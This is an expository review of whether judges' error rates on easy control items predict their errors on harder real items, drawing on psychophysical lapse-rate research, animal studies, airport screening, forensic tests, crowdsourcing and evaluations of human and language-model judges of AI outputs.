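Treutwein and Strasburger, in *Fitting the psychometric function*, trace the fitting of such curves back at least to Gustav Fechner's work of 1860. Researchers mostly want a person's threshold, the stimulus level at which the person reaches a certain accuracy, such as 75%. They may also want the slope, which shows how quickly accuracy improves around that level. Lapses are a nuisance for this purpose, and researchers often set the lapse rate to zero or a small constant.

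In an example from *The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001), an observer does a visual detection task in six blocks of 50 trials and makes no mistakes in the first 49 trials of the easiest block. On the last trial, the observer blinks, misses the stimulus and guesses wrong. If the researchers have set the lapse rate to zero, this one error cuts the fitted slope almost in half, from 1.045 to 0.560.

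On a curve that rises to 100%, an error on a very easy trial is almost impossible, so the fitting procedure has to flatten the whole curve to make that error more plausible. If the procedure can also adjust the lapse rate, it estimates that rate at 1.4% and leaves the slope almost unchanged, at 1.062.

Wichmann and Hill then ran 672,000 simulated experiments with lapse rates from 0% to 5%. Setting the lapse rate to zero made the slope estimates up to 30% too low. Collecting more trials didn't reduce this bias, and it made the researchers more confident in the wrong answer. They recommended letting the fitting procedure choose any lapse rate up to 6%, which they found left the estimates essentially unbiased with 480 or more trials. (An observer who really lapses more often than that, they write, "requires extra encouragement, or possibly replacement".)

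In 2012 the psychologist Nicolaas Prins tried to reproduce this result. His paper's abstract reports that he confirmed the bias from ignoring lapses but found that fitting the lapse rate didn't remove it. Prins adds in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* that the remaining bias was worst in adaptive experiments, where the person's earlier answers determine the difficulty of the next trial. Adaptive methods often concentrate trials near the threshold, which provide little information about lapses.

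Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide to fitting these curves, illustrates the problem with a simulated observer who never lapses. The observer does 3,000 trials at five levels of difficulty and gets between 62% and 85% right. A curve with no lapses fits these results about as well as one with a lapse rate of 10%, because the two differ only on trials easier than any in the experiment. The 3,000 trials therefore provide almost no information about the lapse rate.

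The guide's main remedy is to include "free trials", which many psychophysicists call catch trials. These are so easy that any error is almost certainly a lapse. They are equivalent to easy control items, and both work because the error rate equals *l* when *F* is 1. But if all the trials are very easy, any curve that has reached its top at that difficulty will fit the results, whether accuracy on harder trials is 90% or 60%.

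Researchers who apply a baseline error rate from easy items to difficult ones assume that lapses are the only errors. Psychophysicists who ignore lapses risk the opposite mistake of attributing them to a lack of ability.

Fitting the lapse rate is also a poor substitute for counting errors on easy items. Wichmann and Hill acknowledge that their fitted lapse rates were inaccurate, because lapses are rare and many can't be distinguished from ordinary errors on harder trials. This didn't matter to them, since they only wanted better estimates of thresholds and slopes. Researchers who want to subtract the effects of lapses from disagreement need an accurate estimate of the lapse rate.

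### Typical lapse rates

According to *Psychophysical measurements in children*, the lapse rates of trained adults rarely approach 5%. But even one person's rate can vary between experiments, and Wichmann and Hill mention fitted values from 0% to 5% for a single observer. Children lapse much more often. In an earlier study by the team behind *Psychophysical measurements in children*, 350 schoolchildren aged 7 to 12 compared the pitch of sounds and got 19% of the easy catch trials wrong. Their individual error rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

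The invented study's 5% rate would be high for trained adults in a laboratory, but they usually answer a simple question about a light or sound that lasts about a second. A judge reading a twelve-page report has many more chances to lose concentration, so laboratory rates can't replace a baseline measured on the task itself.

Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysics with children*, asked 70 children aged 6 to 9 and 19 adults which of two patterns of dots was moving faster. Each person did the task under three procedures, each with 16 catch trials in which the difference in speed was large. Just over half the participants made no errors on the catch trials. The youngest children made the most errors and the adults the fewest.

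Manning and colleagues doubled the error rate to estimate how often someone was answering at random, because a random answer is right half of the time. A person with one error in 16 would then be answering at random on 12.5% of trials. (Researchers subtracting a baseline from disagreement should use the undoubled rate, since a lucky guess gives the correct verdict.)

In simulations, answering at random on 25% of trials worsened the measured threshold by about a quarter of the difference between the youngest children and the adults. Most of that difference therefore probably came from ability, and catch-trial errors alone would not have revealed how large it was.

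Even errors on catch trials may not all be lapses. Manning and colleagues point out that a child may have forgotten how to respond, lost motivation or found the whole task extremely difficult. A child who got every catch trial right may still have lapsed on other trials.

### Are lapses equally common on hard items?

The psychometric function uses the same *l* at every level of difficulty. The Palamedes guide says it is usually fair to make a similar assumption, that people lapse equally often in different conditions of an experiment, because lapses by definition don't depend on the stimulus. But defining lapses this way doesn't make people equally careless on easy and hard items. Animal experiments have tested the assumption in more detail, since rats and monkeys will do thousands of trials.

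In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* (Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues, 2021), 17 rats judged in 347,537 trials whether a series of events was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. The events were clicks, flashes or both, and a correct choice earned a drop of water. The researchers fitted a curve to each kind of trial and added the lapse rates for very slow and very fast series. The total averaged 6% with both clicks and flashes, 17% with flashes alone and 21% with clicks alone. If slow and fast series are equally common, the error rate on extremely easy trials is half of each total.

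Clicks and flashes together might have held the rats' attention better. To test this, the researchers mixed in trials that paired clicks with flashes at a constant 12 per second, too close to the boundary to be of much use. The rats had to pay attention to recognise these trials, so inattention should have caused as many lapses as on ordinary trials with both signals. But the rats lapsed more often when the flashes were uninformative.

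Pisupati and colleagues explain this by exploration. An animal that isn't sure which action pays best may sometimes try the one that seems worse, in case it turns out to be better. In their model, the lapse rate on one side is

1/(1 + e^(−*βr*))

subtracted from 1, where *r* is the reward for the correct choice and *β* falls as the animal becomes less certain. If *βr* is 3, the lapse rate is 4.7%. If uncertainty reduces it to 2, the lapse rate rises to 11.9%.

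The model predicts that changing the reward for one choice should affect lapses only on trials where that choice is correct. Three rats given a reward 1.5 times larger for "fast" lapsed less on fast series and no less on slow ones. Three other rats given a smaller reward for "fast" lapsed more on fast series only. The lapse rate should have changed on both kinds of series if lapses came from simple inattention, and on neither if they came from slips of movement.

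The rats chose the wrong side about 1% of the time or less on another type of trial, in which a light showed them where the water was, even though these trials were mixed in with the others. For a human judge, the closest equivalent is an attention check. If people behave similarly, attention checks could underestimate even the lapse rate on the ordinary task.

Pisupati and colleagues call errors lapses only if they would persist however easy the stimulus became. The easiest stimulus in an experiment may still be hard enough to cause some ability errors. If *F* were 0.95 on the control items in the invented study, and half of the judges' guesses were right, a 5% error rate would imply a lapse rate of 2.6%. Nearly half of the errors would then be ability errors.

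### Lapses as exploration in monkeys

Ebitz, Sleezer and colleagues (2019), in *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses*, found other evidence for exploration in two rhesus macaques. On each trial, a monkey chose among three options that differed in colour and shape. One feature, such as blue or a triangle, earned a reward until the monkey had made 15 correct choices, and then the rule changed without warning. An error shortly before a change was a lapse, because by then the monkey had usually learned the rule. After a change, the monkey could make the opposite error by sticking to the old rule.

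Across 89 sessions, monkeys stuck to the old rule less after a change in sessions where they had lapsed more before it (a correlation of −0.52). If lapses came from tiredness or lack of interest, one might expect both errors to increase in the same sessions. The correlation was clear in the monkey with 62 sessions but weak and statistically insignificant in the one with 27. The monkeys' choices also depended more on recent rewards in sessions with more lapses, which suggests that they were learning more.

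The monkeys then gave themselves cocaine over six to seven weeks, in sessions separate from the task. Their lapse rates in the ten trials before a change fell by 7.1 and 4.0 percentage points, and a larger share of their errors came from sticking to the old rule. Ebitz and colleagues conclude that cocaine reduced exploration. The study had no control group without cocaine, but performance had been stable beforehand, and a statistical check suggested that practice didn't explain the changes.

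### When a lapse isn't really a lapse

Some errors that look like lapses may depend on what happened on earlier trials. In *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues (2024) studied 152 rats that heard clicks from the left and right and had to go to the side with more clicks. The rats averaged about 37,500 trials each. After winning on one side, they tended to favour that side on the next trial, although the correct answer didn't depend on the previous trial.

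Gupta and colleagues explain this with a model in which a rat adds up evidence until it has enough to choose. If the last trial biased the rat toward the left, it starts closer to choosing left and may do so before it has taken in strong evidence for the right. On another trial, it may start closer to choosing right. When researchers average all the trials, accuracy seems to level off below 100%, just as it would if the rat sometimes ignored the evidence. But these lapses are only apparent, because strong enough evidence would still overcome the rat's initial bias.

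Adding the effect of earlier trials improved the model for 147 of the 152 rats, even after a penalty for the added complexity. On average, about 17% of lapses varied with trial history and so might not be true lapses. Six other rats could respond whenever they liked, and they were faster when wrong than when right. The model predicts this too, since a rat that starts a trial close to making the wrong choice needs little time to make it.

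A judge who has just approved several good reports might similarly lean towards "fit" on the next one. The error rate on control items would then depend partly on the items before them, and a judge might miss more flawed controls if most of the real reports were sound. Researchers can vary the order of the items and check whether errors on controls depend on the judge's previous verdicts.

### What the animal studies suggest about human judges

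The animals learned after every choice whether it had earned a reward, so trying a different action could teach them something. People who judge AI outputs often get no such feedback and have little to gain from deliberately giving a verdict they think is wrong. Exploration is therefore a doubtful explanation for their lapses. Gupta and colleagues also note that large effects of trial history are common in rodents but not in humans or other primates. Smaller effects may still occur in people, as when translators accepted fewer AI suggestions just after catching a planted error.

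But there are some signs that human lapse rates also depend on the task. Pisupati and colleagues cite studies in which people lapsed more when the rules were abstract or hard to put into words, and one on the sense of balance in which people lapsed less when they could combine information from several senses. These studies don't give a lapse rate for people reading AI-written reports, but they make it risky to assume that judges lapse equally often on simple control items and on long, confusing real ones.

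In the invented study, a change in the lapse rate would matter less than the difficulty of the reports. If *F* is 0.7 and the lapse rate on the real reports doubles from 5% to 10%, a judge's error rate rises from 18.5% to 22%, and the rate at which two judges disagree rises from 30% to 34%. The doubling adds 3.5 points to the error rate, while the fall in *F* from 1 to 0.7 had already added 13.5. It is therefore more important to know how far *F* falls on real items, and studies of screening, forensics and annotation offer some evidence on this.

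## Evidence on whether error rates carry over to harder items

Judges' results on control items can carry over to real items in two senses. The ranking carries over if the judges who do best on control items also do best on real items. The error rate carries over if judges get the same share of both kinds of item wrong. Suppose one judge gets 2% of control items and 20% of real items wrong, and another gets 8% and 30% wrong. The ranking is the same on both kinds of item, but the average error rate rises from 5% on control items to 25% on real ones.

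A strong correlation between judges' scores on control items and real items is evidence about how the judges rank in reliability, but not about their error rates on real items, because the correlation would be just as strong if every judge made 20 percentage points more errors on those items. The ranking is enough for researchers who want to exclude careless judges or give more weight to reliable ones, but they need the error rate to subtract the disagreement caused by errors from the total.

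### Airport X-ray screening

Many airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. Screeners know about these tests but not when they will happen. Airports also run covert tests, in which auditors try to carry real prohibited objects through security. Comparing results from the two kinds of test shows whether screeners' performance on projected images carries over to real objects.

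Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, made this comparison with four years of records from a European airport. The records included 728 screeners' responses to projected images, about 1.2 million in total, and the results of 1,184 covert tests. For each covert test, they calculated how many projected images the same screener caught in the six months before and after it.

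Screeners who caught more projected images also caught more real objects. For each standard deviation increase in their detection rate for projected images, screeners had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, after allowing for object type, checkpoint, machine and test complexity. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests overall. From that baseline, a screener one standard deviation above average would pass about 85%, and one a standard deviation below would pass about 72%.

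The ranking therefore carried over to a moderate degree. Earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues cite a study that found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. Differences in caution may also explain some of the link. A screener who raises the alarm at the slightest doubt will catch more projected images and more real objects without being any better at telling them from harmless ones, and the researchers had no usable data on false alarms to check for this.

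Screeners' error rate on projected images didn't carry over to real objects. They caught a larger share of the projected images, and Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of those shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of actual threats. At that rate, screeners would miss 10% of projected images, compared with the 21% of real objects they missed in covert tests. The average detection rate for projected images was below 90% in the first two and a half years and rose over time.

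If the error rate in the invented study doubled in the same way, from 5% on control items to 10% on real reports, errors would cause 18 percentage points of the 30% disagreement instead of 9.5. The estimated share of ambiguous reports would fall from 51% to about 38%, assuming that judges split evenly on them.

Even the 79% depends on how hard the auditors made the tests. The airport graded most of the tests for complexity. Under the researchers' model, an average screener at one checkpoint, using one type of machine, would catch a gun about 82% of the time in the simplest tests, 61% in the middle grade and 35% in the most complex. A screener would have to be more than five standard deviations above average to do as well on the most complex tests as an average screener does on the simplest. The airport's staff reviewed the difficulty of each test after they knew the result, so they may have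 graded some tests as harder because the screener had failed, but this bias would have to be large to explain a gap of 47 percentage points.

Projected images may be easier partly because they look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), raters judged that 34% of the images had a visible artifact or showed an unrealistic scenario. In some images, the object seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Such flaws affected 8% of images of objects inside baggage and 65% of images of objects among loose items in a tray. Raters tended to find the object easier to recognise when the scenario was less realistic (a correlation of −0.53).

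Screeners may also have learned to recognize the images. The average screener at the airport saw 345 projected images every six months, drawn from two libraries of about 1,000 object images each. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the library images every year.

### Why easy items are bad at ranking judges

Buser and colleagues also worked out how many projected images an airport needs to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured reliability, the share of variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. A common minimum for reliability is 0.7.

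Reaching that level took 93 images per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last six. By then screeners were catching more of the images, and as more screeners approached a perfect score, the differences between their scores shrank. Chance variation shrank too, but more slowly. The researchers conclude that about 100 images are enough if the average detection rate is below 90%, and advise airports to replace the easiest images when the rate gets close to 90%.

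Reliability depends on the number of items in a predictable way. If a test has reliability *r*, a test with *k* times as many items has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, matched the airport's data well. It implies that 20 images per screener would have given a reliability of about 0.33 in the first six months and 0.20 in the last. If judges of AI outputs differ from one another about as much as these screeners did, the 20 control items per judge in the invented study will do little to show which judges are better.

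Low reliability doesn't make the estimate of the average error rate less precise. If every judge gets 99% of the control items right, researchers will know the group's error rate on such items very accurately but have almost no idea which judges are best. Adding more easy items would eventually let them rank the judges, as the formula implies.

### Forensic proficiency tests

Crime laboratories regularly test their examiners on fingerprints or bullets whose source the test's makers know. Kelley, Gardner and colleagues surveyed 322 fingerprint examiners who had just taken a widely used commercial test (*How do latent print examiners perceive proficiency testing?*, 2020). The examiners made few errors and found the test relatively easy, and a computer program rated most of the prints as high quality. The items the examiners considered most like real casework were also the hardest and had the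 lowest-quality prints.

The survey suggests that the error rate on the test is low mostly because the test items are easier than real ones, but it doesn't give an error rate for casework. Nearly everyone did well, so the results also provide little information for ranking.

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes the results of a 2023 firearms test that shows how much the error rate can change with difficulty. About 280 examiners received bullets from a known gun and had to decide whether it had also fired each of four other bullets. It had fired none of them. One of the four was easy to exclude because it came from a different type of firearm, which leaves visibly different marks. The other three came from a second gun and were much harder to exclude.

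The table gives the examiners' answers. Its last column shows how often two randomly chosen examiners would disagree if both gave a definite answer.

| Questioned bullet | Wrongly matched | Correctly excluded | Inconclusive | Disagreement between definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different type of firearm | 1 | 275 | 3 | 1% |
| Second gun, first bullet | 57 | 88 | 135 | 48% |
| Second gun, second bullet | 51 | 92 | 137 | 46% |
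| Second gun, third bullet | 53 | 92 | 135 | 46% |

The same examiners, with the same test kit, wrongly matched the easy bullet 0.4% of the time and the harder ones 19.2% of the time. (The 0.4% is a single answer, so the true rate could be several times higher.)

If researchers had used the easy bullet as a control item and the other three as real items, they would have seen almost no disagreement on the control and about 47% on the real items. Using the formula from the invented study, and again assuming an even split on ambiguous items, they would have classed about 93% of the harder comparisons as ambiguous. But the three bullets did not come from the known gun, so every definite disagreement about them involved an error.

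The marks on the harder bullets may not have been clear enough to settle the question, which would make "inconclusive" a reasonable answer. A committee of the main professional association for firearms examiners investigated the test and found that some examiners had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results and guessed. The rules for answering "inconclusive" may therefore have been ambiguous, which could explain why half of the answers were inconclusive, and perhaps why some examiners guessed, but a match would still be incorrect.

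The test was unusual, since error rates on the same company's firearms tests are generally 1% or less. Scurich and Albright report that the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. The company says its tests don't establish error rates for the industry, although people often treat them that way in court. The 19.2% isn't an error rate for casework either, because nobody has shown that real cases are as hard as those three bullets.

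### What blind tests can and can't fix

Examiners usually know when they are taking a proficiency test. *Blind testing in firearms* points out that the tests differ from ordinary casework even in their packaging and paperwork, and that people may work differently when they know it is a test. Blind tests avoid this by looking like real cases.

Disguising test items doesn't make them as hard as real ones, however. Koehler (2011), in *Proficiency Tests to Estimate Error Rates in the Forensic Sciences*, recommends that test makers draw a random sample of real cases, produce new evidence that resembles it and rate each item's difficulty. Examiners would then receive this evidence without knowing that the items are part of a test. The resulting error rate would apply to casework because the items would represent casework.

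Forensic scientists can follow this advice because they can make hard items whose right answers they know. Whoever fired the bullet knows which gun it came from, even if no examiner can tell. Researchers who study AI outputs can do something similar by planting a subtle flaw in a sound report. But they can't copy a random sample of real reports this way, because some of those reports may have no single correct verdict.

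They also need a way to tell how difficult the real items are. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* uses measurements of fingerprint images to predict how difficult a comparison will be, which makes it possible to estimate error rates for comparisons of similar difficulty. Long reports and computer programs have no equally obvious measure of difficulty, although length is a plausible start.

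### Crowded photographs

Some real items are harder because there is more to check. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, online workers drew a box around every face in a photograph. The researchers chose 140 photographs, ten for each number of faces from 1 to 14, and left out any with statues or cartoon characters that might or might not count as faces. This removed an obvious source of ambiguity, so most of the remaining errors should be real mistakes.

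The 24 workers in the basic version of the task became less accurate as the number of faces increased, and they found a smaller share of the faces. The accuracy measure compares each true face with the worker's box, scores a missed face as zero and averages over all the faces in the photograph. Having more faces would not by itself lower this average, so the drop means that a typical face in a crowded photograph got a worse box or none at all.

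Workers may have been less accurate on crowded photographs because the faces were smaller, and they labelled smaller faces less accurately. But they also spent less time per face when there were more faces, so they may have become less careful. Pay gave them a reason to hurry, because they earned 16 cents for any photograph with up to seven faces, which is just over 2 cents per face for a group of seven. Pay can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell with the number of faces when the researchers paid 4 cents per face.

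In this study, too, the error rate did not carry over to harder items. The rate measured on portraits would have been too low for crowds, even though finding a face is a simple task and the instructions were the same. The study also suggests that lapses may become more common on longer items.

Length has a second effect when judges give one verdict on a whole output. Suppose a judge has to decide whether every face in a photograph is labelled, and has a 5% chance of missing any one face. In a photograph of 14 faces, the judge has a 51% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.95^14), even without getting less careful. A judge who has to confirm that every figure in a long report is correct has the same problem.

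The researchers tried several ways of improving the work, but only visible gold raised average accuracy above that of the basic version. Visible gold means control items that show workers the right answer as soon as they have finished. This feedback complicates measurement, because an error rate from workers who regularly get it may underestimate the error rate of workers who don't.

### When planted bugs are harder than real ones

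Control items with planted flaws aren't always easier than real items. OpenAI researchers trained a language model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how they tested it on two sets of bugs. Contractors had inserted the first set on purpose. ChatGPT had made the second set by itself, and a human reviewer had already caught those bugs.

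The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average, partly because the researchers wanted them to be subtle. The contractors who inserted the bugs had access to an AI critic and were supposed to check that it missed each one at least once in three attempts. The reviewers who looked for the bugs had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

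This comparison doesn't show that planted bugs are harder to catch than natural ones in general, because the natural set contained only bugs that somebody had already found. Suppose a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each of the easier half of natural bugs and a 10% chance of catching each of the harder half. Of the bugs that a first reviewer catches, 90% will be easy ones. A second reviewer will therefore catch about 82% of that set (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%), but only 50% of all natural bugs. Planted bugs that reviewers catch 60% of the time would look harder than the natural bugs in the study, even though they are easier than natural bugs as a whole.

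Researchers could easily underestimate the baseline error rate when they write control items. If they copy the kinds of errors that earlier judges have reported, they will leave out the kinds that judges overlook.

Judges overlook some natural errors. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated as flawless. When the critic reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with its criticism. In 24% of these cases, people agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second reviewer checked flawless-rated answers without any criticism, the rating dropped this far only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and a persuasive critic can also mislead people. Still, many of the errors probably went unnoticed until the criticism pointed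 them out.

A smaller experiment in the same paper measures the error rate more directly. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a programming-contest problem had passed the contest's tests, without running the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. Ambiguity can't explain much of this decline, because the tests determined which solution was right.

### When planted bugs are easier

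*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern among 917 students in an introductory programming course who were using a language model to write code. If the model's code failed a set of hidden tests, the student received it unchanged, with a natural bug. If the code passed, a second step replaced it with a version containing a small injected bug, such as a counter that went up by two instead of one.

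When the first code students received had an injected bug, their next attempt to fix it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 51% for a natural bug. Among students who edited the code themselves instead of asking the model again, the rates were 92% and 63%. Students with an injected bug also made smaller edits, typically changing 4 characters instead of 24.

These figures measure how well students repaired bugs, not how well they detected them. The students could see that the code had failed its tests, whereas a judge reading an AI-written report usually has no such signal. The comparison also makes injected bugs look easier to repair. The system injected a bug only when the model had produced a correct solution, so the student's request had been good enough and undoing one small change would fix the code. A natural bug often meant that the request was wrong or incomplete. When a student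 responded to an injected bug by asking the model again, the researchers counted the attempt as a success if the new code would have passed without the new bug the system added. Pădurean and colleagues therefore don't treat the gap as a measure of how much harder natural bugs are.

But the design resembles the usual way of planting a flaw in a sound report, which produces good work with one local error. Natural failures can be more spread out. An AI system that misunderstands what a client wants may produce a report whose figures are all correct but whose whole analysis answers the wrong question. A judge who catches every wrong number can still miss that kind of failure, and control items with changed totals won't show how often this happens.

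Planted flaws can thus be harder or easier than natural ones, depending on how researchers make them and which natural ones they use for comparison. Neither study tests whether people rank the same on both kinds of bug, since neither compares each person's scores on the two. The students would be a useful group for this, because many of them saw both kinds.

### Errors on ambiguous text

Most of these studies used items with one right answer. *VariErr NLI*, in which annotators labelled pairs of sentences and later reviewed the reasons for each label, also includes ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues used it to study whether annotators make more errors on ambiguous items, and reached opposite answers under their two definitions of an error.

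Under the first definition, the correct label for each item is the one whose reasons the annotators accepted most often, and any other label is an error. By this definition, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on unambiguous ones. For a typical annotator and item, the fitted model implies an error rate of roughly 6% on unambiguous items and 35% on ambiguous ones, so the rate is about six times as high.

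Under the second definition, a label is an error if the annotator who gave it later decides that the reason for it doesn't make sense. Ambiguous items had lower odds of such an error (odds ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.92). The implied error rates are about 8% on unambiguous items and 6% on ambiguous ones.

The two definitions can give different results. Suppose three annotators choose one label, a fourth chooses another, and all four stand by their reasons. The fourth annotator has made an error by the first definition, but nobody has made one by the second. If all four instead choose the same label and one later rejects their own reason for it, that annotator has made an error only by the second definition. Ambiguous items tend to produce cases like the first, because people can have good reasons for different labels and stick to them.

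The way the researchers identified ambiguous items also affects both results. They counted an item as ambiguous if annotators had accepted reasons for more than one label, so every such item has at least one label that differs from the consensus. With about four labels per item, one differing label is enough to produce an error rate of roughly 25% by the first definition. The definition of ambiguity therefore accounts for much of the 35%.

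The second result may also come partly from how the items are grouped. If the only annotator who chose an item's second label later rejects it, and nobody else accepts it, the item can be left with one accepted label and count as unambiguous. Some withdrawn labels therefore fall in the unambiguous group, which raises that group's error rate. Chew and colleagues say that their measure doesn't show that ambiguity causes errors.

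The second definition is closer to what control items measure, because people are likely to withdraw a label they gave by accident. Taken at face value, the lower odds would mean that slips are no more common on ambiguous items than on clear ones, which would support applying error rates from control items to harder ones. But this definition misses many ability errors, because an annotator who has misunderstood a sentence may misunderstand it again. The four annotators also differed greatly in how readily they rejected their own reasons. In the researchers' model, someone one standard deviation above average has more than three times the average odds of doing so. The error rate therefore depends on how strict people are with themselves, and four people are too few to show what is typical.

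The first definition can't supply a baseline for the real items either, because it counts defensible minority verdicts as errors.

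## Control items when the judge is a language model

A language model doesn't get tired or click the wrong button, so it makes fewer of the lapses that easy control items detect in people. But it can make the same mistake every time an output has a certain kind of flaw, and other models may make that mistake too. Control items for model judges therefore have to test for systematic errors.

### Consistency and accuracy

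Researchers can easily run a model on the same item many times. Ten runs on 20 control items give 200 verdicts, as many as in the invented study, but they test the judge on only 20 items. The repeated runs show how much the judge's verdicts vary by chance, not whether they are right, because a judge that passed every report, including the flawed ones, would be perfectly consistent.

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested three model judges in this way. The smallest, Gemma 3 4B, had to pick the better of two answers to questions that required a web search. It changed its verdict on repeated runs less than 0.5% of the time but matched the reference verdicts only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

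Researchers can learn more by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the wording of the instructions or the order of two answers being compared. After such changes, Gemma 3 4B reversed 14% to 16% of its verdicts on the same task. Another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, changed its score by more than the permitted one point 15.9% of the time when Hassell and colleagues reordered the scoring criteria, compared with 4.0% on unchanged repeats. One answer's score fell from 9.5 out of 10 to 2.0.

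Swapping the order of two answers can reveal errors even if researchers don't know which answer is better. If one is better, a judge that picks whichever comes first must be wrong in one of the two orders. If the judge reverses its verdict on 16% of such pairs, at least 8% of its verdicts across both orders are wrong. If the answers are equally good, a reversal may only mean that the judge had no reason to prefer either. Swapping won't reveal the errors of a judge that always prefers the longer answer, because it picks the same answer in both orders.

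### Planted flaws

Planting flaws in correct outputs tests a judge's accuracy directly. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used this method to test whether model judges notice an AI agent's mistakes in patients' electronic health records. The study started with 193 correct runs, which had passed both a benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Ghafouri made 416 copies with one planted error each and had six judges assess the copies and the originals separately. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that the judges weren't just reacting to edited text.

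When the judges had access to the full record of each run, they flagged on average 84% of the faulty runs and 6% of the correct ones. Their detection rates depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Planted error | Faulty runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 99% |
| Wrong patient | 98% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 95% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 95% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% |
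| Action reported but never carried out | 80% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 78% |
| Clinical value misreported | 49% |

The same judges would therefore have a false-pass rate of 2% if the control items involved the wrong patient, and 51% if they involved misreported values. However, some of the 51% may be due to ambiguity. In a review of 40 "safe" verdicts, nine had explanations that included the fact that a reported value contradicted the record. If the instructions don't specify whether such a mistake makes a run unsafe, "safe" may be a defensible verdict.

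The correct originals showed that the judges flagged runs indiscriminately when they saw only the agent's final answer. They flagged 56% of the correct runs, and they flagged faulty runs no more often. In *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark of planted errors in chains of reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate partly because it flagged chains readily, including 29.6% of the unaltered ones.

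Model judges also often fail to notice missing facts, a weakness people may not share. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) planted errors in notes of medical consultations and checked whether a judge scored the flawed note below the original. Guessing would succeed half the time. Eight versions of the judge succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact had been removed. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

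Combining eight verdicts instead of using one raised the best version's success on omissions only from 58.5% to 63.4%. Even with eight verdicts, it flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of perfect notes when it assessed them one at a time. A model told to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note did better, flagging 36.9% of omissions with a 6.2% false alarm rate.

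These control items were hard to make. Fox and colleagues couldn't use the clinicians' own notes as sound items, because all 98 differed from the transcript in some important way, so they had to repair the notes first. They also made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, but only 71 of the results passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

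Language models can plant flaws too, but the judge's measured error rate depends on which model plants them. Hassell and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna correctly judged 96% to 97% of ordinary answers to school mathematics problems. It detected 41% of the flaws planted by one model and 55% of those planted by another. A second model had checked that the flaws were real, but it may have accepted some harmless changes.

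### Harder problems and stronger systems

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) measured how model judges' errors change with question difficulty. Fifteen models answered about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each model then judged answers from all 15. Every question had a known correct answer, so ambiguity should explain little of the result. The paper rated a question's difficulty by how often the models answered it correctly.

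Judges rejected correct answers more often as the questions got harder. They often solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the given answer, which can lead to a false rejection when their own solution is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of false rejections on hard problems.

False passes became much more common when a stronger model had written the answer. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong answers from weak models tended to contain contradictions or other obvious errors, while those from strong models were coherent. False passes had no consistent relation to the difficulty of the question.

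These models are now old, and current judges are surely better at spotting the same errors. But the systems they judge have also improved, so researchers who reuse last year's failures as control items may underestimate how often a judge accepts this year's failures.

### Correcting the pass rate

If researchers know how often a model judge wrongly passes bad outputs and wrongly fails good ones, they can correct its reported pass rate. The judge passes most of the good outputs and a few of the bad ones, so

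observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-failure rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate.

Rearranging this gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-failure rate).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to model judges.

Suppose a model replaces the ten people in the invented study and has the same error rates on the control reports, 8% false passes and 2% false failures. If it passes 71% of the real reports, the corrected pass rate is (0.71 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08 − 0.02), or 70%.

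The correction matters more when few outputs pass. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The model recognised 87.1% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. Correcting for these error rates lowers an observed match rate of 5% to about 2%, but leaves an observed rate of 20% at 20%.

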